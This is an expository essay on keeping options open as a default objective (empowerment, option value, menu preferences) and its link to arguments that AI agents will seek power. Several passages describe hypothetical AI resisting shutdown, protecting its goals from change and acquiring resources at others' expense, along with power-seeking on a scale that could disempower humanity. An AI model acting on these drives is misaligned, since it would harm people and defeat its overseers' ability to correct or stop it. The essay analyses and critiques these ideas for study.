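# Keeping Options Open as a Default Objective, and Its Link to Power-Seeking

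## Goals, options and the claim that most goals favour power

An agent that keeps its options open prefers whichever situation lets it bring about more outcomes. It can follow this rule when it has nothing more definite to guide it. People follow the rule without much thought. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and they expect most people to answer yes even with no bottle to open. Most people would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned, even without a particular plan for the money or the freedom.

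Two groups of researchers have built on this idea. One works mainly on robots and simulated organisms, and proposes the rule as a built-in objective for machines that have no task. The other studies the risks of advanced AI, and predicts that capable agents will gather resources and control regardless of their task. The proposal and the prediction share much of their mathematics, so it is easy to miss that they start from different assumptions about the agent's goal.

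### Ends, means and options

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected effects, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help with a final goal. If someone buys a train ticket to visit a friend across the country, the visit is a final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one.

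The same thing can be both a final goal and a means to other goals. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival. A machine designed to place no final value on its survival would still have a reason to keep existing, because it has work to finish.

An option is a future outcome or course of action that the agent can still bring about. Under an option-preserving objective, an agent prefers situations from which it can reach more outcomes, whatever those outcomes are worth. A machine built with this objective has open options as its final goal. In the prediction that most goals favour power, options are only a means to some other goal. An agent with another goal is willing to give up options once it can achieve that goal, but an agent whose final goal is open options has no such reason to give them up.

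Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A very capable machine might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. If Bostrom is right, intelligence alone does little to determine a machine's final goal, so the only safe predictions about a superintelligent machine are ones that hold for almost any goal it might have.

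### Utilities, rewards and policies

The standard model of a rational agent uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent rates a quiet evening at home at 0.6, a good concert at 1 and a bad concert at 0. If the concert is equally likely to be good or bad, going out has an expected utility of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for a quiet evening, so the agent stays at home.

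Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, argues that an AI that can rewrite itself will come to behave like an expected utility maximiser. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so it keeps driving between them, burning fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. He expects a self-modifying machine to find and remove such weaknesses. Bostrom is less sure, and makes a related point about incoherent beliefs. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having them, and may save effort. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts arguments like Omohundro's, but still assumes maximisation because it is the usual account of being good at choosing means. The assumption doesn't restrict what the goal is, but it does mean that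 a theorem about maximisers applies to real machines only to the extent that they resemble one.

Most of the mathematics on options uses a more detailed model, the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, the probabilities that each action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns each state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state.

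Rewards arrive over time, so the model also needs a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. A path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is worth

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.81. Future rewards count for almost nothing when γ is near 0 and nearly as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

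The model assigns rewards to individual states and adds them up, which Tarsney calls a fairly specific assumption about the agent's goals. For example, the model cannot represent the goal of visiting each of three rooms exactly once unless the states record which rooms the agent has already visited. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome, and only that outcome has utility.

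### Two Doors

A very small environment, here called Two Doors, is enough to show most of the disagreements. An agent stands at a junction. The left door opens into a single room, A. The right door opens into a corridor, from which the agent must enter one of three rooms, B, C or D. Once in a room, the agent cannot leave.

Each of the four rooms has a worth drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The junction and the corridor are worth 0. The environment therefore has six states, the draws determine the reward function, and a policy consists of choosing a door and, behind the right-hand door, a room. The rooms on the right are one step further away, which matters only to an agent that discounts the future.

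*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its theorems with a slightly larger version of this layout. The agent can go left, go right, or enter a state it never leaves. The right side of the map contains a copy of everything on the left, and more.

The right door in Two Doors keeps more options open. Whether the agent has any reason to take it depends on who knows the draws and when they learn them, which the layout doesn't show.

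### Three ways of having no specified goal

Researchers use "no specified goal" for three different situations.

The agent may have no goal at all. In Two Doors, this means it values every room equally. Every path then has the same expected utility, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one path to another, even to keep its options open. Any preference for the corridor has to come from a rule that a designer or evolution has added. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) looked for such a rule to guide organisms "wherever more specific drives have not (yet) been established". They point out that sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all increase what their owner can do. They propose empowerment as a common measure of such advantages, defined by how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses.

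The agent may instead have a goal that it will learn later. A household robot, for example, leaves the factory before anyone has decided what it will do in the house. In Two Doors, such an agent picks a door without knowing what the rooms are worth, but finds out before it has to enter one on the right. This gives it a reason to care about the corridor, where it can use the information. Economists call the gain from choosing later, with more information, option value. Salge and colleagues discuss both this case and the previous one. Their hypothesis about behaviour concerns organisms "in absence of specific goals", but they also ask when empowerment would help with a task specified afterwards. An argument for the rule in one case may not apply to the other.

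In the remaining case, the agent has seen the draws and knows its goal perfectly well, but we don't know what that goal is. If A is the best room, the agent goes left, and the three rooms behind the other door don't affect its choice. We can still ask how many such agents, over many possible draws, would go right.

The default rule is for agents that have no goal or do not yet know it, while the convergence prediction is about agents whose goals we don't know. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, correctly describes the prediction as a claim about what to expect "even if we don't know" a superintelligence's ultimate goals.

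Tarsney models an observer's ignorance of a system's goals with a random goal, meaning a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other and excludes no region of possible utilities. He gives probability zero to utility functions that rate every outcome the same, arguing that a system with such a function has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. His results about random goals therefore don't cover goalless agents, and can't show that a goalless agent would, or should, keep its options open.

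An agent that will learn its goal later is easy to confuse with one whose goal is unknown only to observers, because both can be modelled by drawing a goal at random. An agent that does not yet know its goal chooses an option based on the average over possible goals. If only the observers are uncertain, they use the average to predict how a population of agents will behave, and no agent in that population acts on it.

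Much of the disagreement over AI and power comes from confusing these cases. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises two doubts that need separate answers, then sets both aside for the sake of argument. The first is why an intelligent machine must have desires at all, when so much technology does its job without any. If this doubt is sound, the prediction doesn't apply to the machine, but that is no evidence about what machines with goals would do. The second is that a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible desires. Here the machine does have a goal, and the objection is that observers know more about that goal than a random draw assumes.

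### The thesis in Omohundro's and Bostrom's words

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, argues in its abstract that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. Omohundro claims that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" will show certain drives, which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He says these systems will model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit as utility functions, protect those functions from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

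Omohundro's example in the talk is a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so being off is very bad by its own standards, and it resists. Space, time, matter and free energy are useful "for almost all goals", including chess, so the robot tries to get more of them, with no built-in concern for who loses out. The argument doesn't require the robot to be malicious, or even to want to live. Omohundro allows for odd exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately change its own goals by adopting a desire for revenge, even where revenge would harm it, and letting its enemies know.

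Bostrom's version is more careful, and it became the standard one. He argues that attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal because it averts trouble that would interfere with almost everything else.

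"Many" and "likely" are much weaker than "of any design", and Bostrom gives exceptions that justify the weaker wording. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken all the accessible resources may have nothing to expand into. He thinks the argument is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, which might have no natural stopping point even with a modest goal. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it has made 32, as long as the checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about.

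Power is not on either list. Tarsney notes that the concept plays little explicit part in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, and that later writers presented it as what the entries have in common. In his own account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, which links power directly to options. A destroyed agent has only one possible future, while a surviving agent can usually bring about that future by doing nothing, and can bring about others too. Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they base their power-seeking theorems on that definition.

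Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to get whatever you want at no cost, then of course it is good to have, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to seek those. To predict anything about an agent with unknown goals, observers need a measure of power they can apply without knowing the goals.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Bostrom starts from the premise that certain things would help with most goals, and infers that many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both argue that the conclusion does not follow from the premise alone.

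Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time that he values more than the money and would probably fail. Thorstad adds a different kind of drawback. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

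A common reply is that costs shrink as ability grows. A superintelligence could get rich in an afternoon, for example, so it would have little reason not to. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. This seems right about Thorstad's kind of cost, since no amount of skill makes robbery less unfair. It is less convincing about time, effort and the risk of failure, which greater ability does tend to reduce for a very wide range of goals. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion relies on reductions of that sort, particularly on probes that copy themselves, so that a single launch is enough for all later expansion.

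Two Doors gives a simple example of the gap. Adding a toll to the right door doesn't change how useful it is to be in the corridor, with three rooms to choose from, but every agent will go left if the toll is high enough.

Thorstad also distinguishes seeking a moderate amount of power, as most people do when they ask to be paid, from seeking enough to permanently disempower humanity. This distinction matters most for the debate about AI risk, because the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity depends on agents that seek power on that scale and accept what it does to everyone else. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model during training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, accordingly treats the thesis as a claim that capable and goal-directed systems may find such behaviour useful under some conditions, and leaves whether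 a particular trained system does so as a matter for evidence.

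## When not knowing the goal is a reason to keep options open

A household robot that leaves the factory without a task has a good reason to keep its options open until someone gives it one. The argument has four premises:

1. The robot does not yet know its goal.
2. It will find out before it has to make a choice it cannot undo.
3. Its options differ in worth, and which one is best depends on the goal.
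4. Keeping them open costs less than the later choice is worth.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. A robot that already knows it will wash dishes gains nothing by waiting to choose its tools. If it learns its job only after throwing away every tool but the mop, it can no longer choose a tool to suit the job. If each tool would do every job equally well, the robot needs only one. And if it carries so many attachments that it can't fit through the kitchen door, it loses more by keeping them all than it gains.

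Economists worked out most of this in the 1970s, some by studying how people choose between menus and others by studying land that can't be restored once it's built on.

### Menus and future tastes

Suppose a diner books a restaurant months ahead but orders only on the night. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) models people who, like this diner, choose a set of options first and choose from it later. They consider a menu at least as good as any shorter menu made from the same dishes, and they may strictly prefer a combined menu to each of the menus it combines.

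A diner who knows exactly what she will want has no use for extra dishes. If she will want fish, a menu of fish and lamb is worth as much to her as a menu of fish alone. So if she prefers the two-dish menu to both one-dish menus, she is behaving as if she isn't sure what she will want. Kreps proved that, under what Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, call weak axioms, such a person ranks menus as if by a formula. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, writes it as

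V(A) = Σ π(s) max u_s(x), with x in A.

Here A is a menu and x is a dish on it. Each s is a taste the diner might have later, and π(s) is the probability she gives to having it. The number u_s(x) is how much she would enjoy dish x if she had taste s. The maximum is her enjoyment of the best dish on the menu for that taste, and the sum runs over all possible tastes. V(A) is the value to her today of being able to order from menu A later.

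Say she is equally likely to want fish or lamb, and the dish she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0.2. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 0.6 to her in advance. A menu with both is worth 1, because she will always get the dish she wants.

The maximum comes inside the sum because the diner learns her taste before she orders. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) presents a related model in which the decision-maker also expects to learn her taste before choosing. If the diner had to order when she booked, the maximum would come outside the sum, and the two-dish menu would be worth 0.6, the same as either dish alone.

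Kreps's theorem describes how some people choose, but people with quite different expectations about their future tastes can fit the same description. Sadowski points out that an observer who sees only choices between menus can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. Lowering a taste's probability and raising its utilities in proportion leaves the value of every menu unchanged. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks menus drawn from three dishes only by how many dishes they contain. She could have this ranking because she expects to want one dish and care nothing for the other two, but doesn't know which one she will want. She could also have it because she expects to have a strict ranking of all three.

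She might also simply like long menus, without any expectations about her future tastes. An option-preserving objective is roughly this kind of preference. Even if a machine with that objective will never have another goal, it could make the same choices as a machine that is uncertain about its future goals. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a goalless agent ought to prefer the longer menu.

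Later researchers found ways to infer more about the chooser. Dekel and colleagues determine the set of possible tastes by letting menus include lotteries over dishes, and they also allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit in advance. Sadowski separates beliefs from utilities by letting the menu depend on public news. In his example, a retailer's contract may fix the order size or leave it open, depending on a report about consumer confidence. The retailer values the open contract because it expects to know more about demand when it orders, and ordering the wrong amount is costly.

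### Two Doors, with and without later learning

In Two Doors, suppose the agent learns the worths of B, C and D in the corridor, before choosing among them, and for now doesn't discount the future. The left door leads to room A, which has an expected worth of 1/2. Behind the right door, the agent gets the best of three draws. The probability that all three fall below a number t is t³, so the best draw averages 3/4. The right door is therefore worth 1/4 more than the left, and the agent should be willing to accept a penalty of up to 1/4 to go through it. In Kreps's formula, each possible set of draws is a taste.

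Now suppose the agent never learns what the rooms are worth. B, C and D each have an expected worth of 1/2, the same as A, so choosing blindly among the three is no better than having only one. The corridor still leads to three rooms, but the agent gains nothing by accepting a toll to reach them.

There are many cases in between:

| What the agent learns in the corridor | Value of the right door | Highest toll worth paying |
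|---|---|---|
| The worths of B, C and D | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The worths of B and C | 17/24 | 5/24 |
| The worth of B | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| All three worths with probability 0.4, otherwise nothing | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that learns only the worth of B, for example, enters B if it is worth more than 1/2 and otherwise picks C or D without knowing its worth. The number of rooms is the same in every row, so an agent that only counted rooms would pay the same toll in all five cases, including the last, where the money would be wasted.

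The rooms also have to differ in worth. If B, C and D always had the same worth, the corridor would be worth 1/2 even to an agent that learned everything. With a discount factor γ, the agent compares 1/2 with 3γ/4, so without a toll it should go right only if γ is above 2/3.

Finally, an agent that doesn't know its goal usually still knows something about it. If it has good reason to expect A to be worth 0.8, it should go left, even though the other door leads to more rooms and it would learn what each of them is worth before choosing one.

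### Choices that nobody can undo

The case for waiting before an irreversible choice has the same form. Arrow and Fisher made it in 1974, as did Henry in a separate paper, about whether to develop or preserve natural land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model with two periods. Developing the land now settles its use in both periods. Preserving it now leaves the second period open, and by then the planner will know what each use is worth. Fisher compares this planner with one who also preserves the land now but plans the second period using only today's expectations. The difference is the option value:

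E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]).

E stands for expected value, and "preserve" and "develop" stand for the second-period benefits of each use. Two Doors gives the same kind of difference, 3/4 − 1/2.

Option value in this sense is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it and do what looked best beforehand. Tarsney uses the same reasoning to show that free information never shrinks the set of results an agent can bring about, and connects it with a theorem that Good published in 1966. The value also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a planner who cares only about average returns should still give something up to be able to choose later. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older "option value" that does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

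Fisher also explains why the first two premises depend on each other. Postponing a decision has value only because the planner learns something by waiting, and that information has value only because the decision is still open.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that might become farmland. Preserving the forest in both periods yields 320 if its ecological value turns out to be high and 60 if it turns out to be low. Preserving it now and converting it later yields 140 either way. A planner who waits to learn the forest's ecological value will therefore end up with 320 or 140. If the high and low values are equally likely, waiting yields 230 on average, while committing to permanent preservation yields 190. Converting the forest immediately is the best choice only if it yields more than 230, but an analyst who overlooked the option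 to wait would set the threshold at 190.

Option value varies a lot in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation. But it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a substantial option value when they surveyed 158 people about paying to clean up Clear Lake in Iowa now or waiting a year to learn more. The compensation people implicitly required for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay.

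Sometimes both courses of action are irreversible, as in the OECD chapter's example of climate policy. Cutting emissions now requires spending that can't be recovered, but waiting for better science allows irreversible warming. The planner can't decide just by trying to keep options open, because either choice closes some, and so has to compare what those options are likely to be worth.

Economists also disagree about how far the argument for delay extends beyond all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and does so if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. It fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

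### The cost of staying uncommitted

Waiting usually carries some penalty, and its benefit tends to shrink as the agent learns. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) modelled an agent choosing between a known reward and an uncertain one. The agent learns about the uncertain reward through noisy observations and has to move to the one it chooses. Delaying the choice was often the best policy when the two rewards were hard to tell apart at first and the penalty for waiting was small.

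They also calculated when more observation stops being worthwhile. If each observation has a typical error of σ, then after j observations the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1)).

This comes to about 0.28σ after one observation and 0.04σ after ten. Once waiting for another observation costs at least this much more than reaching a reward, the agent can ignore all later observations without losing anything.

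Extra options also have diminishing returns. If there are n rooms behind the right door and the agent will learn what each is worth, the best room is worth n/(n + 1) on average. A second room adds 1/6, a third adds 1/12 and a tenth adds 1/110. The gains still shrink, but more slowly, if a few rare rooms can be worth enormously more than the rest. An agent that has to give up a fixed amount of value for each extra room will therefore stop adding rooms at some point.

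An agent that can calculate expected utility doesn't need a separate rule for keeping options open. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, make this point with a measure they call brittleness. An action's brittleness is how far it falls short, on average across possible outcomes, of the action that would have been best in each. They prove that the least brittle action is the one with the highest expected utility. If the agent has listed its possible goals, given them probabilities and worked out what it will learn, expected utility already includes the value of flexibility, so a bonus for keeping options open would count that value twice.

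The rule is more useful to an agent that can't do the calculation, perhaps because it hasn't thought of some of the goals it might acquire. Chávez and Shachter distinguish questions that a decision-maker has already framed, such as how a coin will land, from possibilities that never entered the analysis, such as an opponent having a heart attack while the coin is in the air. To show how hard it is to prepare for the second kind, they imagine someone ferrying missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. The boatman has planned for a broken oar and a sudden storm, but not for the leak that the boat then springs.

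No plan can cover everything, so Chávez and Shachter suggest testing how each action would do if beliefs about the known uncertainties shifted. They hope this will give some idea of how the action would cope with surprises. The action that does best on this test may not have the highest expected utility, because the test treats every possible shift as equally likely even when the decision-maker knows they aren't. Similarly, keeping options open is a reasonable default only as a rough substitute for a calculation the agent can't carry out, and the agent should drop it when it has better information.

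### An agent with no goal at all

None of this gives an agent a reason to keep its options open if it has no goal and never will have one. In Kreps's formula, every menu has the same value to such an agent, however many options it contains. Like Tarsney, Sadowski rules this case out at the start, with an axiom that requires the chooser to prefer at least one thing to another.

Several posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI, argue that an agent with no known goal must still seek power. *Orthogonality thesis is wrong* sets out three rules. An agent that knows its goal should pursue it, and an agent that knows it has no goal can do anything. An agent that doesn't know its goal should "prepare for any goal", which the post equates with seeking power. The post argues that no agent can be sure it will never care about anything, so every intelligent agent without a known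 goal falls under the third rule.

*Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof* gives a short version of this argument. An intelligent agent eventually realises that there are things it doesn't know it doesn't know, and concludes that it might care about something without knowing it. It therefore searches endlessly for that thing, and the search amounts to seeking power.

One commenter makes the most basic reply by asking why the agent should care about preparing at all. Any answer can be met with another "why?" until the proponent names something that the agent simply values, and then the agent has a goal. In *Alignment is not intelligent*, the proponent puts the case to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude first raises the same objection, that caring about future preferences already looks like a goal. It later gives in, but a commenter points out that people can talk language models into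 a lot of things. The proponent answers that the concern arises from uncertainty about the future, which nobody can deny. But uncertainty about the future doesn't make an agent care about it, just as it doesn't make a thermostat care.

The proponent's everyday examples are more persuasive. A traveller sensibly accepts free checked baggage without knowing what might go in it, or keeps a mysterious object because it may turn out to be useful. But in both cases the traveller already wants the journey to go well and is unsure only about which means will help.

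A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* uses two cases to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a change of final goal. Someone who hates chocolate today but will love it tomorrow may have good reason to buy some now, because they want to enjoy themselves on both days. A kind person with a 1% risk of becoming a violent psychopath has no reason to collect the home addresses of possible victims. If anything, they should make those people harder to find. In both cases, what the person values now determines whether they should help their future self.

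The proponent responds by describing a machine that values only cups now but will value only paperclips starting on New Year's Eve. The only action it can take is to start a paperclip factory, which needs six hours to begin production. The proponent asks when the machine should start the factory. The commenter answers that it has no preference, since every starting time produces the same number of cups. This follows from the machine's description, but the proponent finds it hard to believe. Many readers probably will too, because they imagine a person who would still be around at midnight wanting paperclips. To make the machine start the factory in time, a designer would have to give it some concern for its later goal.

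So besides its four stated premises, the argument for the household robot assumes that the robot, or whoever programs it, already cares how well the robot will serve the goal it later receives. This assumption is easy to miss in the diner's case because people normally care about their own future enjoyment, but a machine has no such concern unless something has put it there.

Another reply is that preparation might harm the unknown goal. Commenters on *Orthogonality thesis is wrong* suggest the goal "do not prepare", and object that goals such as doing minimal work or using minimal resources don't lead to power-seeking. The proponent replies that seeking power is the only "rational goal", meaning one that follows from logic alone, but that is the claim in dispute. Even so, preparation can do harm only if the goal concerns how the agent behaves along the way, or if preparing uses up something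 the goal needs. Otherwise an extra option can't hurt, because the agent can leave it unused. An agent that knows nothing about its goal can't rule out either kind of harm, so it has to judge how likely they are.

Some versions of the argument appeal to values that exist independently of any agent. *Orthogonality thesis seems wrong* suggests that there may be undiscovered objective values, which an intelligent machine would have to take seriously. A commenter replies that the machine could know about such values and ignore them. *Orthogonality thesis is wrong*, from the same proponent, argues that an outcome of infinite utility might exist, and that even a tiny chance of reaching it should outweigh everything else. This assumes that the agent has a utility function and maximises it without limit. Even then, as another commenter notes, there may be infinite harms as well as infinite benefits,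 and the usual comparison of expected utilities may not recommend anything.

Even if a machine does care about an unknown later goal, it doesn't follow that it should seek power endlessly. Claude also raises this point, suggesting that moderate capabilities might be enough for most possible preferences. The proponent answers that more power always gives more options. That may be true, but the tenth room in the corridor was worth only 1/110, and a sensible agent would turn it down if getting it meant giving up more than that.

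Even if the argument about goalless agents succeeded, it would not refute the orthogonality thesis. As a commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* observes, the thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, not about agents with none. The argument's proponent believes the same reasoning would lead an agent with a definite goal to abandon it and seek power instead, because any goal might change. But an agent that values paperclips has a reason to prevent that change, since a future self that wanted something else would probably make fewer paperclips.

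A machine could also end up keeping its options open for other reasons. A commenter on the same post distinguishes the goals a newly created mind could have from those that the survivors of a long competition for resources would have. Competition would remove at least the obviously suicidal goals, and might well favour agents that avoid dead ends, whether or not they had any reason to. A designer could also build in the preference directly. A company might do this with a household robot if it expects customers to assign the robot jobs later. The robot would then have a goal from the start, and the company would have to decide how the robot should measure its options.

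## How open options are measured

The simplest way for a robot to measure its options is to count them. Programs that play board games have long used a similar measure called mobility, the number of different moves a player can make. Klyubin and colleagues call it a powerful heuristic in games such as Othello. Counting works less well outside board games, where different actions may have the same effect and the effect of an action may be uncertain. Ten buttons that all ring the same bell give a robot no more options than one button does. A robot whose wheels slip on a wet floor can't rely on reaching every place it can steer towards.

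### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment, which deals with both problems by treating the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions go in at one end, and whatever they change reaches the agent's sensors at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the greatest amount of information that the actions could carry into a later sensor reading:

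E = max I(A; S), taken over all choices of p(a).

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses after the last of them, and p(a) gives each possible sequence a probability. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two. It is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the reading:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If k readings are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ k bits, so it is 0 when only one reading is possible. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading for someone who doesn't know what the agent did, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty they have left once they find out.

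The formula takes a maximum because empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. The calculation finds the probability distribution over action sequences that would transmit the most information.

If the agent can reliably produce any of k different readings, its actions fully determine the reading, so H(S|A) is 0. H(S) is largest when all k readings are equally likely, so the empowerment is log₂ k bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of readings the agent can reliably produce.

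In Two Doors, suppose the agent senses only which room it ends up in. Inside room A it has one possible outcome, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The corridor leads to three rooms, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. From the junction the agent can reach all four rooms, which gives 2 bits. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the most empowerment will therefore take the right door. Once in the corridor it has no basis for choosing a room, since its empowerment would be 0 in all three. If it could also wait at the junction, it would stay there forever, because going through either door lowers its empowerment.

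The 2 bits at the junction come from entering all four rooms equally often, which means going left only a quarter of the time. An agent that chose each door half the time would get 1.79 bits. The gap can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. If the agent picks all its actions equally often, it gets less than a tenth of a bit, because it nearly always ends up in the same state. If it instead spends half its choices on the action that leads to the different state, it gets 1 bit, the correct value for two reliable outcomes.

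Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If the corridor floor is slippery, and the agent enters the room it chose 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, the corridor's empowerment drops from 1.58 bits to 0.66, even though the agent can still end up in any of the three. Two reliably reachable rooms would give 1 bit, so they score higher than these three unreliable ones. Jung and colleagues also express empowerment as an "effective number" of outcomes, which is about 1.6 rooms for the slippery corridor.

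Outcomes also count as different only if the agent can tell them apart. If B and C looked the same to its sensors, the dry corridor would have only 1 bit. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control. They equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, although an unharmed agent in room A also has zero empowerment. They argue that an agent maximising empowerment will avoid death without being programmed to.

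### Looking ahead, and what it costs

Empowerment depends on n, the number of actions the agent looks ahead. On an open grid, an agent that can stand still or step in four directions can reach 5 squares within one step, 221 within ten and 841 within twenty. Its empowerment is then 2.3, 7.8 and 9.7 bits, so doubling a long horizon adds only about two bits. Klyubin and colleagues point out that anything unusual stands out against this slow growth. For example, empowerment jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include an object the agent can move.

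The measure leaves out anything beyond the horizon. Suppose the passage behind the right door were so long that its three rooms lay five steps further on, with no stopping or turning back. An agent looking three steps ahead would score both doors at 0 bits and have no reason to prefer the right one.

A longer horizon can also lower the number of effective outcomes. Jung and colleagues work through an environment with three states. In the first, one action usually leaves the agent where it is, and the other usually moves it to the second state. From there it can stay or drop into the third, which it can never leave. The first state has 1.71 effective outcomes for one step, 2.17 for two and 2.02 for five. The number falls after rising because the agent becomes less able to remain where it started as the horizon grows.

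Looking far ahead is difficult mainly because it takes so much computation. An agent with five actions has 125 possible sequences of three actions, but almost 10 million of ten. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, begins by making all the sequences equally likely. It then gives more probability to those whose results differ most from the average, and repeats this until the figure settles. The algorithm has to compare every sequence with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues kept the number small by holding each action for several time steps, so that a sequence of three to five actions covered a useful stretch of time.

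They also had to add artificial noise to their simulations. When a computer tracks positions exactly, different actions nearly always lead to slightly different states, so almost every state would get the maximum score. Noise blurs together outcomes that are nearly the same. The experimenter chooses the amount of noise, which determines how different two outcomes must be to count as separate options.

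### Experiments with empowerment

Jung and colleagues measure empowerment in a standard test problem, in which a taxi moves around a five-by-five grid with some walls and four marked stops. A passenger waits at one stop and wants to go to another. The taxi can move in four directions, with a 20% chance of moving at random instead, and it can try to pick up or drop off the passenger. Calculated over three actions, empowerment ranges from about 2.2 to 4 bits, and is lower in the corners than in the middle. It also rises at and around the stop where the passenger is waiting and, once the passenger is aboard, around the destination.

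These are the places a taxi driver would want to go, although the calculation includes no fares. The result is less surprising because the designers gave the taxi two actions that have an effect only at those stops, so it can do more there than elsewhere.

Jung and colleagues report, from earlier work by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, that empowerment in mazes roughly follows a place's centrality. An agent that maximises empowerment will settle near the spot with the shortest average distance to a randomly chosen destination. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the kicker and stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. This is good evidence for the rule in the case of the household robot that will get its job later, if the robot could be sent anywhere and only needs to get there quickly. In a maze, unlike in Two Doors, the agent can usually turn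 back, so a bad position delays it but doesn't rule out any destination.

The best-known experiment uses a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. Engineers normally program the controller to keep the pole upright, but Klyubin and colleagues had it choose whichever push led to the state with more empowerment. It could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and it looked ten pushes ahead, which gave 1,024 sequences covering about 0.6 seconds. It measured only the pole's angle at the end of each sequence, sorted into 101 bins.

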